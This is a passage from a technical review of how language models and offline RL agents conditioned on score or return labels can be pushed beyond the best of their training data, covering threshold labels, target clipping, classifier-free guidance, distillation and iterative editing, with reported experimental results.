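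Every response in the top bin gets the same label and the same weight in training, so nothing in the loss favors the better ones. Let $q_v(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of training responses to prompt $x$ that have label $v$. Li and colleagues show that the average loss on these responses is

$$\mathcal{L}_v(\theta)=C_v+\epsilon_v(\theta),\qquad \epsilon_v(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_v(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v)\big),$$

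where $C_v$ doesn't depend on the model. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by bringing the model's responses closer to the labeled ones. Let $J_v$ be the average score of the model's responses to the training prompts and $\bar r_v$ the average score of the training responses with that label. Then

$$|J_v-\bar r_v|\le (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\sqrt{\epsilon_v/2}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 keeps the model's average within 0.1 of the bin's average. Better training moves the model's average closer to the bin's, whether it starts above or below. The bound covers only the training prompts, so the gap could be larger on new ones.

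To get past this limit, Li and colleagues used the threshold labels described earlier, with the lower edge of each bin as a threshold. A response in the fourth bin is then an example of exceeding both the third and fourth thresholds. They hoped the model would learn how responses change as the threshold rises and continue the pattern when given the highest threshold.

They wrote the thresholds in words so that the model could use what it had learned in pretraining. Their label for a programming task is a request for a correct Python solution with an efficiency score above 0.82, followed by a note that scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most efficient.

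### Toxicity and code results

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model. For the toxicity task, the original model responded to 85,000 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the responses. Each fine-tuned model then generated five responses to each of 5,000 test prompts. For the programming task, the training data were 20,000 Python solutions, each scored for efficiency against reference solutions. Programs that failed their tests scored 0.

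| Training method | Toxicity of the worst of five responses | Prompts with a toxic response | Programs that pass | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25% of responses, no labels | 0.139 | 3.2% | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| Good responses repeated, no labels | 0.132 | 2.9% | 72.7% | 0.598 |
| One token per bin | 0.134 | 2.7% | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Bins described in words | 0.129 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 0.662 |
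| One token per threshold | 0.125 | 2.5% | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Thresholds described in words | 0.115 | 1.9% | 77.7% | 0.714 |

Thresholds described in words did best on every measure. The efficiency score partly reflects the pass rate, because failed programs score 0. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average efficiency of the programs that worked, which was 0.78 for fine-tuning without labels on the top 25%, 0.91 with one token per bin, and 0.92 with worded thresholds. Bin tokens achieved nearly all of this gain in efficiency, and worded thresholds improved on them mainly by producing more programs that worked.

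The results were similar with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model, except that bin tokens no longer helped with code. The efficiency score was 0.515 without labels, 0.501 with bin tokens and 0.610 with worded thresholds. Worded thresholds also worked best for recommending music, where the labels were customers' ratings.

Threshold labels also give the model extra training on the best responses. To check whether this explained the gain, Li and colleagues repeated the good responses in the same way but left out the labels (the second row of the table). Repetition alone produced about 23% of the improvement in the efficiency score and 29% of the improvement in toxicity.

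The control may not match the labeled data exactly. If we take its description literally, it has five copies of each top-bin response and four of each response in the next bin, so the top bin makes up 56% of the control data, compared with 67% of the data with threshold labels. But the labels do seem to matter, because worded thresholds beat every model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned without labels on subsets ranging from the top 60% of responses to the top 10%.

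In another test, Li and colleagues conditioned the model on raw scores instead of bins. One version passed the score through a learned layer, and the other wrote it as text with two decimal places. Toxicity rose to 0.179 and 0.168, respectively, and the efficiency score fell to 0.485 and 0.506. Both versions did worse than fine-tuning on the top 25% without any labels. Raw numbers worked well for controlling length in some of the previous section's experiments, but a quality score gives the model much less information about what to write. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to having few examples of each exact score. Using more than five bins generally improved results until the top bin held too few responses.

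Results also depended on removing the lower thresholds. When Li and colleagues kept all of them, toxicity with worded labels rose from 0.115 to 0.156, which is worse than without labels, and the efficiency score fell from 0.714 to 0.658. A model that had learned the labels perfectly would respond to the top threshold the same way regardless of what it had seen under the lower ones, so this model evidently confused the labels to some extent. Sharing between labels could help the model apply good behavior more widely, but it can also spread bad behavior.

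### Raising the threshold beyond the training labels

Li and colleagues then set new targets by multiplying the highest training threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24. With a top threshold of 0.80, for example, a factor of 1.04 means requesting a non-toxicity score greater than 0.83. As the factor increased, performance first improved slightly and then declined, though it generally remained better than that of most competing methods. The researchers suggest that the model's understanding of language helps it adapt to a slightly more ambitious target, but not to one far from its training.

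The slight improvement at small factors could be due to chance, since the standard deviation across three training runs at the original threshold was 0.004 for toxicity and 0.010 for the efficiency score.

Most of the raised targets were also within the range of the training scores. The top threshold is the lower edge of the top bin, so about a fifth of the training responses already exceeded it. Some of them probably scored above 0.83 or even 0.90 but were still labeled "greater than 0.80". Li and colleagues describe the new thresholds as unseen but interpolated. But raising the code threshold of 0.82 by a factor of 1.24 gives 1.02, which is impossible because the label gives 1 as the maximum. Part of the decline may come from contradictory instructions like this one.

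Their broader claim is that threshold labels let a model exceed the average quality of the top bin, possibly with behavior that doesn't appear in the training data. The responses that exceed the top threshold are exactly those in the top bin, so exact conditioning on either label would give the same distribution. Any difference must come from how the network generalizes, including what it learns from the other labels and what it had already learned about the words in them. Li and colleagues accept this, and say their bound applies to threshold labels too.

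Even a clear gain over the top bin's average wouldn't show that any response beat the best one in the training data. The toxicity measures are based on the worst of five responses, so they improve when a model makes fewer bad mistakes, even if its best responses stay the same. The efficiency score can't exceed 1. On easy problems, the model with worded thresholds passed 92.4% of the time and scored 0.922, so its working programs averaged about 0.998, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

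A cleaner experiment would remove all responses above some score from the training data, request a higher score, and check whether any response scores above the cutoff. Even then, a pretrained model might just be reproducing better text from pretraining.

### Collapse in reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems. The agent usually has no pretraining, and the best return in its data is often far below what an expert can achieve, so a higher return is easy to measure. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a target far above the data as a request to extrapolate, which the training objective doesn't constrain. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set a Decision Transformer's initial target above the highest theoretically possible return, although targets that are too high or too low hurt performance.

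In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared a Decision Transformer with RvS on simulated walking and running robots. RvS is a simpler network that receives only the current state and the average reward per step that it should still collect. The return an agent achieved typically followed the target up to about the best return in the data, but could drop sharply when the target was higher.

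The worst failures came from RvS on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Nguyen and colleagues set the target to an expert's return and scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. RvS scored 16.2 when trained on data from a mediocre agent. When trained on that agent's whole training history, including its early failures, it scored −0.4, slightly worse than random. The Decision Transformer scored 34.5 with the same training history and target.

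The Decision Transformer was more robust, apparently because it could ignore the target. It receives states and targets as separate tokens, so it can give an unfamiliar target little attention and still predict a reasonable action. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by combining each state and its target into one token. The agent's return then depended strongly on the target and fell quickly once the target went beyond the training range.

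*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) also found that several variants of the Decision Transformer often achieved returns far from the target. On HalfCheetah, changing the target had almost no effect.

A score label is a separate piece of text in the prompt, so a transformer can ignore it. A language model given an out-of-range label may then produce an ordinary response instead of a terrible one. That is safer, but it doesn't show that the model used the requested score.

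### Why no single target works best

No single target return was best for every dataset when Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. They tried 0.8 and 1 times the highest return in the data, and 1 and 2 times an expert's return. With data from a mediocre agent, the best target was 0.8 times the highest return in the data. With that agent's training history, or with a mixture of mediocre and expert data, the best target was the highest return in the data.

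In a wider comparison, Liu, Yang and colleagues (*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, 2025) set RvS's initial target at 70%, 90% or 110% of the way from a random agent's return to an expert's. The table shows the scores for some of their nine datasets, scaled so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Robot and training data | Target of 70 | Target of 90 | Target of 110 |
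|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre agent | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 85.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Walker2d, mediocre agent | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Walker2d, mediocre and expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 |

The best target depends mostly on what the data contain. Mixed data include many expert episodes, so a target of 110 is close to returns that were common in training. An agent that imitates the mediocre HalfCheetah data without labels scores about 43, so even a target of 70 is probably beyond most of those episodes. Raising it further hurts performance more. On the mixed Walker2d data, a target of 90 gave only 69.2, probably because it falls between the returns of the mediocre and expert episodes, where there were few training examples.

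The highest recorded return isn't always a good target either. It may come from a single unusual episode, which tells the network little about what to do in general. A target that suits the start of an episode can also become impossible later. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot climbing stairs. After one bad step, the robot can no longer reach the top in time, but its target still requires it to. The network never trained on this combination of state and target, so its next action is unpredictable.

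Text has a similar problem, because the best available score varies by prompt.

### Clipping and conservative regularization

The easiest remedy is to clip the target, replacing any value above a chosen limit with the limit. Clipping needs no new training, and a developer could easily add it to a system like SteerLM that accepts any digits. But the developer still has to choose the limit, and the results above show that the highest recorded return is sometimes too high. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, clipping also rules out any improvement that a higher target might have brought.

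They instead trained the agent to handle high targets safely, which they call conservative regularization. The training program takes the episodes with returns in the top 5% and adds a random amount to their targets, enough to push each initial target to or past the highest return in the data. It then penalizes the agent for departing from the recorded actions. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{r_\tau>\hat r_{95}\}\,\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t\big(a_t-\pi_\theta(s_t,\omega_t^{\varepsilon})\big)^2\right],$$

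where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $r_\tau$ the return of episode $\tau$, $\hat r_{95}$ the 95th percentile of returns, $a_t$ the recorded action and $\pi_\theta(s_t,\omega_t^{\varepsilon})$ the action the agent chooses in state $s_t$ with the inflated target. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, the agent learns to respond to an impossible target by doing what the best episodes did.

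Nguyen and colleagues combined this with a sampling rule that favors high-return episodes without discarding the others. With an expert's return as the target on every dataset, the combination raised RvS's average score on nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5, and its score on the HalfCheetah training history from −0.4 to 40.4. On Walker2d, the results with this target matched or beat those of ordinary RvS with the best of the four targets they had tried. The sampling rule alone improved results at high targets but didn't stop the collapse.

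The agent learns to treat all targets above the data like the best recorded returns, so the choice among them makes little difference. The method has to be applied selectively. Applying it to half or all of the episodes gave poor results on the Walker2d training history, because the agent then connected high targets with the actions of bad episodes. Making the penalty ten times stronger also hurt performance.

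A developer could do something similar with text by relabeling some responses that scored 4 for helpfulness as 5 or 6. A request for a 6 would then produce the same kind of response as a request for a 4. This would prevent strange behavior, but the response would be no more helpful than a 4.

Regularized agents can still outperform their training data. On two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues set the target to five times the best return in the training data, and their agents achieved returns much higher than that best return. However, it's doubtful that the out-of-range target caused this.

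The regularized agents that also used the sampling rule scored 19.1 on Qbert and 1.4 on Seaquest, on a scale where a human player scores 100. Chen and colleagues trained agents to imitate a similar amount of data from the same source without return labels, and those agents scored 17.3 and 2.1. An agent can probably beat poor data like this by making typical good moves more consistently, as the chess models did at low temperature.

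Yang and Zhang take nearly the opposite approach and train the agent to keep responding as the target rises. They add a second network, a critic, that estimates the return each action will bring. During training, they raise or lower the target slightly and penalize the agent if the critic's estimate moves in the wrong direction. They prove that as the target grows without limit, the agent chooses the action the critic rates highest, if the data cover all possible actions.

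This gives very high targets a definite meaning, but the agent depends on the critic. If the critic overrates an action, a high enough target will make the agent select it. The proof also assumes that the training data have complete coverage, but real data leave out many actions.

### Choosing the target from the data

Ding and colleagues argue that ordinary conditioned agents treat each target as a separate problem. High-return episodes are rare, so the agent learns how to act at a high target from only a few examples. It doesn't use the many low-return episodes, even though these show which actions tend to fail.

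Their remedy uses Bayes' rule, which gave the formula for exact conditioning earlier, to build the agent from two networks:

$$p_\theta(a\mid s,R)\;\propto\;p_\theta(a\mid s)\,p_\theta(R\mid s,a).$$

One network predicts how often an action occurs in the data, and the other predicts the returns that follow it. Every episode helps train the second network. If an action usually leads to a low return, that network gives a high return a lower probability, because the probabilities of all the returns must add up to 1.

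The same networks also estimate which returns are still possible from the current state. Ding and colleagues use this to choose a new target at every step. For a chosen probability $\delta$, the target is

$$\theta_\delta(s)=\max\{r: P(R\ge r\mid s)\ge\delta\},$$

and the agent conditions on getting at least that much. With $\delta=0.1$, it aims for the top tenth of the returns it expects from its current state. On Walker2d, this target started at a medium value while the robot was standing still, then rose as the robot began to move.

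With data from Walker2d's training history, the full method scored 80.6. The same networks scored 72.2 when the target started at the highest return in the data and fell by each reward received, and 69.4 when it stayed fixed at that value. A version without the Bayesian structure scored 67.1. With mixed expert data, all four scores were between 109 and 111, so the method mattered mainly when good episodes were scarce. According to the paper, lowering $\delta$ improved results in tests, but a very small value can make the target unreachable again.

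The user can no longer request a particular return, and the two networks need more computation. Moderate selection at each step could also add up to very strong selection. Ding and colleagues prove that the agent's KL divergence from the behavior distribution is at most $-N\log\delta$ over $N$ steps. With $\delta=0.1$, the limit after six steps is 13.8, the same as for selecting the best one in a million responses. If a developer applied the method to every token of a text, selection could become strong enough to bring back the problem of mis-scored responses. Choosing one target per prompt would avoid this.

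*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) uses a related idea for app notifications. Its model learns the distribution of future returns, so the operator can request a percentile instead of trying arbitrary numbers. The percentile keeps the same meaning when the possible returns change.

Liu and colleagues train a separate network to predict the highest return that any recorded behavior achieved from each state onward. The agent uses this prediction as its target at every step. It can then beat the best recorded episode with targets that stay within the range of the data.

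Suppose two recorded routes cross at a midpoint. The northern route yields 5 before the midpoint and 4 after it, for a total of 9. The southern route yields 2 and then 6, for a total of 8. An ordinary conditioned agent with a target of 9 collects 5, lowers its target to 4 and stays on the northern route. Liu and colleagues' agent also starts with a target of 9 and collects 5, but the highest recorded return from the midpoint is 6, so it switches to the southern route and finishes with 11.

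Combining routes this way is called stitching, and the simple version can miss a better combination. If the northern route had collected only 1 after the midpoint, its total would be 6, so the agent would start on the southern route and finish with 8. Liu and colleagues fix this by updating the recorded returns, which raises the northern route's total to 5 + 6 = 11. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, enough rounds of updating find the best policy that the data support.

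The network has to estimate the highest return from limited data, and the estimate depends on the method. Suppose half the episodes from some state return 0 and half return 10. With a setting of 0.9, expectile regression, which minimizes a lopsided squared error, gives a target of 9, although no episode returned 9. Quantile regression, which uses absolute errors instead, gives 10 at the same setting. The setting also has to suit the data. In a simulated maze where 10% of the episodes reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% reached the goal, the agent needed 0.99.

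Across the nine robot datasets, RvS with learned targets averaged 65.3 with expectile regression and 66.9 with quantile regression, compared with 58.2 for the best single fixed target. Choosing the best of the three fixed targets for each dataset gives 65.2, so most of the benefit seems to come from finding a suitable target without trial and error. The Decision Transformer, which is less sensitive to its target, improved only from 74.7 to about 76.5.

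The main weakness is again luck, because the highest recorded return from a state may come from a gamble that usually fails. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

Stitching is also much harder in text. Unlike two routes that meet at the same place, two responses never reach the same state after they diverge, because the state includes everything written so far. A response also usually gets its whole reward at the end. The highest supported target at any point is therefore the score of the best recorded response that begins with the text so far, and following that target leads to that response. A language model could still combine parts of different responses by treating similar passages alike, but that would depend on generalization. The method could more reliably provide a suitable target for each prompt, if a network can predict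 the best available score from the prompt alone.

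## Guidance, repeated editing and new sampling as ways past the data

A developer who wants a stronger result than the top label produces can use a label from the training data and amplify its effect on the output, instead of writing a larger number. Researchers first developed this technique, called *classifier-free guidance*, for image generators.

### How guidance strengthens a label

Guidance runs the model with and without the label, then exaggerates the difference. For a label $c$, such as "top bin", the guided distribution is

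$$p_w(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\left[\frac{p(y\mid x,c)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]^{w}.$$

The ratio in brackets is the factor by which the label changes a response's probability. At $w=0$ the label has no effect, $w=1$ gives ordinary conditioning, and higher weights exaggerate the label's effect. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to $p(c\mid x,y)$, the chance that response $y$ earns the label. Earlier methods needed a separate classifier to estimate that chance, which is why this method is called classifier-free guidance.

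Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Raters approve A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 80%. The table shows how often a model guided toward "approved" gives each one.

| Guidance weight | A | B | C | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no label) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| 1 | 34% | 43% | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| 10 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 79% |

Guidance creates no new responses, so approval can't exceed C's 80%, but guidance gets much closer to that limit than ordinary conditioning does. A low sampling temperature would not do this. B is the most common response at a weight of 1, so the model would always give B and get 50% approval.

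Guidance also helps in the earlier example of noisy raters. Ordinary conditioning gives the good response only half the time, but a guidance weight of 2 raises this to 90%.

In a one-step problem, exact guidance with a weight of 3 gives the same result as three rounds of the repeated conditioning that Brun and Sun analyzed, with no retraining. Russo's two-armed bandit needed 230 such rounds, so guidance would need a weight of about 230. A learned model is unlikely to be accurate enough for that. If it overestimated the ratio for one arm by 1%, a weight of 230 would turn the error into a factor of about 10.

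If a fixed reward model assigns the labels, exact guidance on whole responses has no effect beyond conditioning on the label. Guidance raises the probability of the label given the response to a power, and for every response in the top bin that probability is already 1. Guidance could still help a real model that follows its label too weakly, as Dong and colleagues' model did with toxicity.

### Guidance in language models

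A language model applies guidance to each token. If $h$ is the prompt and the text so far, the score for the next token $t$ is

$$\log p(t\mid h)+w\big[\log p(t\mid h,c)-\log p(t\mid h)\big],$$

and the program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Because it rescales at every token, the result can differ from guidance on whole responses. It also roughly doubles the computation.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed that guidance works across many language tasks, using the prompt itself as the condition. They compared the gains to those from doubling the number of parameters. Still, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that few developers use guidance when running large language models.

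High weights can make very rare tokens too probable. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million without the label and one in ten thousand with it. The ratio is 100, so a weight of 3 multiplies the original probability by 100³, or a million, and the token may become the most likely choice. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) deals with this by excluding tokens that are improbable under the ordinary prompt, whatever their ratio.

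Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured how guidance affects a masked diffusion language model, which starts with fully masked text and fills it in over many steps. They used 13 sets of 200 prompts, each with a constraint that a program could check. Every set included some prompts that needed guidance, some that succeeded without it, some that failed either way and some that guidance harmed. Moderate guidance sometimes made the text more fluent, but strong guidance could make it less so. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a small amount of guidance helps at a given step only if the choices it favors tend to have a better chance of eventual success.

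### Guidance toward any reward function

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) connected guidance to reinforcement learning. It used a label with two values, and on offline tasks the agents' performance rose reliably with the guidance weight. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) extended the method to models that generate one token at a time and to any reward that depends on the labeled attributes.

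Their method suits users who know how they value different attributes but not which combination to request. It draws a set $S$ of attribute labels from real examples and computes the reward $r(v)$ that each label $v$ would earn. It then rescales these rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving $\tilde r(v)$. The next token's score is

$$\log p(t\mid h)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S}\tilde r(v)\big[\log p(t\mid h,v)-\log p(t\mid h)\big].$$

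The formula moves the output toward labels with above-average rewards and away from labels with below-average rewards. It approximates a policy that favors tokens according to the reward they are likely to lead to.

Peysakhovich and Berman tested the method on molecules written as text. They trained a 600-million-parameter language model on about 10 billion tokens of molecules labeled with up to 25 properties, then wrote 24 reward functions the model had never seen. The table gives the average score over all 24 and the scores for three of them. A score of 0 is the unlabeled model's average reward, and 1 is the reward for the best target they could identify, with open-ended properties capped at the 10th or 90th percentile of the data.

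| Method | Average | Drug-like, not too fat-soluble | Fat-soluble, low polarity | Heavy and drug-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the best target | 0.73 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Guidance with 64 labels | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 | 2.10 | 2.84 |

Ordinary conditioning beat guidance on average when the best target was known, but guidance did better on four reward functions, including the first two in the table. Peysakhovich and Berman explain that these functions reward a high value of one property and a low value of another that usually rises with it, so few training molecules have the requested combination. The score of 1.16 is not evidence that guidance went beyond the data, because a tenth of the training molecules already exceed a cap set at the 90th percentile.

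Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 improved the rewards somewhat, and raising it to 4 or 8 changed nothing further. They allowed only tokens from the smallest set that holds 95% of the unlabeled model's probability, which probably prevented the damage high weights can do. The main drawback is the extra computation, since with 64 labels the model has to run 65 times for every token. They didn't try the method on ordinary text, where they found that attributes such as helpfulness and humor rarely conflict.

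### Scaling rewards past the teacher

Developers can also build an exaggerated difference into a model's parameters through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and learns to match the teacher's probability for each token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add a reference model, usually the student before training, and set the target

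$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\lambda\big[\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

up to rescaling. This is the guidance formula with the teacher in place of the labeled model. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 copies the teacher, and a higher value exaggerates whatever distinguishes the teacher from the reference.

Their first teachers were copies of the 4-billion-parameter student that had received further reinforcement learning in mathematics or programming. The mathematics teacher averaged 46.0% on four competition benchmarks. The student reached 46.5% with $\lambda=1$ and 48.0% with $\lambda=1.25$. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so a lack of training does not seem to explain why the student did better at $\lambda=1.25$. At $\lambda=1.5$, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang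 and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose ratios are far too large. Responses also got longer as $\lambda$ rose.

Raising $\lambda$ to 1.25 improved the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%, but the student still scored below its 30-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 59.7%.

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with plain distillation in five teacher–student pairs. The method scored 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points higher in four pairs and 6.25 points lower in the fifth, where the teacher came from a different model family. The student's average was below the teacher's in every pair.

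Fang and colleagues used another method to train an 8-billion-parameter student that outperformed its 30-billion-parameter teacher, 76.1% to 73.8%. The method reinforces the changes that distinguish the student from its own pretrained version, but only where the teacher's preferences favor the same changes. A model's own direction of change is evidently not a safe guide without this check, since a smaller student scored zero on all six benchmarks when they removed it, and its responses shrank to 13 tokens or fewer.

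Other recent work tries to make the exaggeration more selective. Sun, Ma and Qin (2026), in *REOPD*, warn that using the same $\lambda$ for every token can lead the student to exploit extreme ratios, so they adjust $\lambda$ according to how reliable the signal seems. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) reports that exaggerating output probabilities made the student worse when the teacher was close to its own starting point. Its method instead exaggerates the change in the network's internal activity, and its students beat their teachers on average across four pairs.

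### Moving through a latent space

Earlier researchers tried to exceed the training range by changing an existing text or protein. *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (Chan, Madani and colleagues, 2021) introduced GENhance, which uses an encoder to turn a sequence into a list of numbers and a decoder to turn them back into a sequence. Training makes one of the numbers rank sequences by the desired attribute, while the others hold the remaining content. To improve a sequence, the program encodes it, shifts that number and decodes the result. The encoder then ranks the decoded sequences.

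In one test of GENhance, Chan and colleagues removed every positive movie review from the training data and generated 25,000 reviews starting from neutral ones. A classifier trained on all the ratings classified 21.4% of GENhance's 1,000 top-ranked reviews as strongly positive, compared with 11.4% for a generator with a separate ranking model. Human judges found GENhance's reviews about as positive as real, mildly positive ones.

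The protein test gives better evidence of extrapolation, because stability has no fixed maximum. The training data were 250,000 variants of part of ACE2, a human protein, with stability estimated by a physics simulation. According to the same simulation, 77% of GENhance's 100 top-ranked designs were more stable than the best training sequence. The figure was 3% for the generator with a separate ranking model, even though its top 100 were also chosen from 250,000 candidates. Choosing the best of many samples therefore explains little of GENhance's success.

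### Repeating small edits

Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, trained a model to make small improvements to a sequence and then applied it repeatedly. To create training examples, they masked parts of a sequence and had a language model fill the gaps. A scorer trained only on the permitted range rated the original and the altered sequence, and they kept pairs whose scores differed slightly. The model learned to turn one sequence in a pair into the other, given an "increase" or "decrease" tag. After training, it made ten edits in a row. It performed better when it proposed five candidates at each step and the scorer chose one.

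The editor gets the same instruction, "increase", at every step, so it never receives an out-of-range label, and each new input differs only slightly from the last. A direct request for a score far above the range immediately gives the model a label unlike those it was trained on. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) found similarly that, with mathematical functions, splitting a large shift into several familiar ones let its model reach distant targets where standard models failed badly.

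This works only if the same kind of edit keeps helping. Adding "very" makes a mild compliment stronger, but a review that already says "very" in every sentence needs a different kind of edit. Small unwanted changes can also build up over ten edits, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that the editor may change a review's factual content along with its tone.

Padmakumar and colleagues trained on restaurant and business reviews rated from 2 to 4 stars, then tried to push ratings above 4.5 or below 1.5. The editor succeeded 61.0% of the time with the scorer and 37.6% without it. GENhance succeeded 38.7% of the time, and a model given the target score directly succeeded 21.5% of the time. They acknowledge that the last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the score-conditioned model had trained only on small edits and had to make a large one.

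For ACE2, the training range ended at a stability score of −4, where lower means more stable. The share of designs below −5 was 0.1% after two edits, 4% after five and 36% after ten. Only 1.9% got below −7, so repeated editing had limits too.

### Where the scorer stops being reliable

The scorer's average prediction for these proteins leveled off at about −3.5, just inside the training range. After ten edits it was −3.57, while the true average, according to the simulation, was −4.66. The scorer still helped the editor choose among candidates, since without it only 6% of designs got below −5. But the program couldn't use the scorer to detect when a design had reached a target outside the range, so the researchers used a fixed number of edits.

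In a third test, the editor started at the edge of the training range, with a natural virus protein used in gene therapy. The scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with measured fitness inside the range and 0.34 outside it, so the scorer helped the editor little. The editor improved on the natural protein 22.3% of the time with the scorer and 18.8% without it, as measured by a second model trained on the full range.

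Hager, Khan and colleagues could not reproduce the 2023 results with the released code (*Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, 2025), and Padmakumar and colleagues told them that the procedure's results vary widely. The exact figures above are therefore doubtful.

Their own method starts with a long random search that proposes edits and uses the scorer to decide which to accept. A language model then learns from the most useful steps. On ACE2, the model got 74.8% of designs below −5 in three steps, while the search got 27.0% below −5 in 83 steps. Running the search ten times longer didn't close the gap, so the model had learned something that generalized beyond the search.

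Hager and colleagues also tested whether several steps work better than one. A model trained to go straight from the first sequence to the best one got 60.9% of its proteins below −5 and 24.2% below −7. A model trained with three steps got 74.8% and 46.4%, so the intermediate steps mattered more for the more distant target. For reviews, a single step worked best, reaching the extreme ratings 73.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the best multi-step version. The model had probably already learned in pretraining what a glowing review looks like, so it needed the intermediate steps less.

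### How new samples move the training range

A developer can extend the training range by sampling new responses, scoring them and training on the results. Suppose the best recorded response to a prompt scored 4. The developer samples 1,000 more, finds one that scores 5, and adds it to the training data with that label. In the next round, a request for a 5 is within the training range. The model didn't need to have learned what the label 5 means beforehand, because the developer found the response through random sampling and scoring.

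Drawing more samples also fills gaps in the data. Three samples usually miss a response that has a probability of 0.1, as in the earlier example, but thirty samples miss it only 4% of the time.

Retraining can reach much rarer responses. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving the best response, and each round trains it on the top fifth of its own samples. If it learned perfectly from unlimited samples, that response would become five times as likely each round, and after 14 rounds the model would give it more than half the time. With realistic numbers of samples, the response wouldn't appear in the early rounds. The model would have to build up to it from partly successful responses, and the scorer would have to rank those above the failures.

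Quark and the first upside-down reinforcement learning agents used rounds like these. Their final scores can far exceed those in the original data even if every request was close to what the model had already seen at that point. To test whether a fixed model can extrapolate, a researcher has to stop adding data before requesting the higher score.

Reinforcement learning also moves the range of scores, usually without labels. The scores of 2.10 and 2.84 in the molecule experiment came from valid molecules very unlike the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman leave open whether these scores reflect real improvements or flaws in the reward functions. When they repeated guidance between stretches of reinforcement learning, training was often unstable. They think the conditional model was out of date because it had learned its labels from molecules that the new policy no longer produced. A developer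 who moves the range therefore probably has to keep retraining the conditional model on labeled examples from the new range.

New samples don't help much if the scorer can't identify the good ones. Chan and colleagues tested two methods that repeatedly retrain a protein generator on its own samples, weighted by a fixed scorer. Only 2% of the top designs from one method and 5% from the other beat the best training protein, compared with 3% without retraining.

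*RISE* (2026) combines new sampling with extrapolation. It trains a language model on new responses with automatically checked rewards, then extends the resulting change and distills the extended model back into the original. Without the checked rewards, each round exaggerated the model's previous change, and eventually the model produced text that never ended. Even with these rewards, the safe amount of extrapolation shrank as training went on.

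## Why changing one requested attribute changes others

A user who raises the helpfulness label from 2 to 4 may get a response that is also longer and more technical. An unrequested change like this is called *leakage*, and the dependence between attributes that causes it is called *entanglement*. Leakage can occur even when the model conditions on the label exactly, because responses with a given score usually differ from the rest in more than one way.

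### Selecting responses is not the same as changing them

Suppose two writers each supplied half of the recorded responses to a prompt. The careful writer's responses are helpful 80% of the time and long 80% of the time. For the hasty writer, both figures are 20%. Neither writer's helpful responses are longer than their unhelpful ones.

When the model conditions exactly on "helpful", 80% of its responses imitate the careful writer, who writes long responses 80% of the time. The rest imitate the other writer, who writes long responses 20% of the time. The share of long responses is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. With "unhelpful", it is 32%. Changing the label from "unhelpful" to "helpful" more than doubles the share of long responses, even though length doesn't make a response more helpful in this example.

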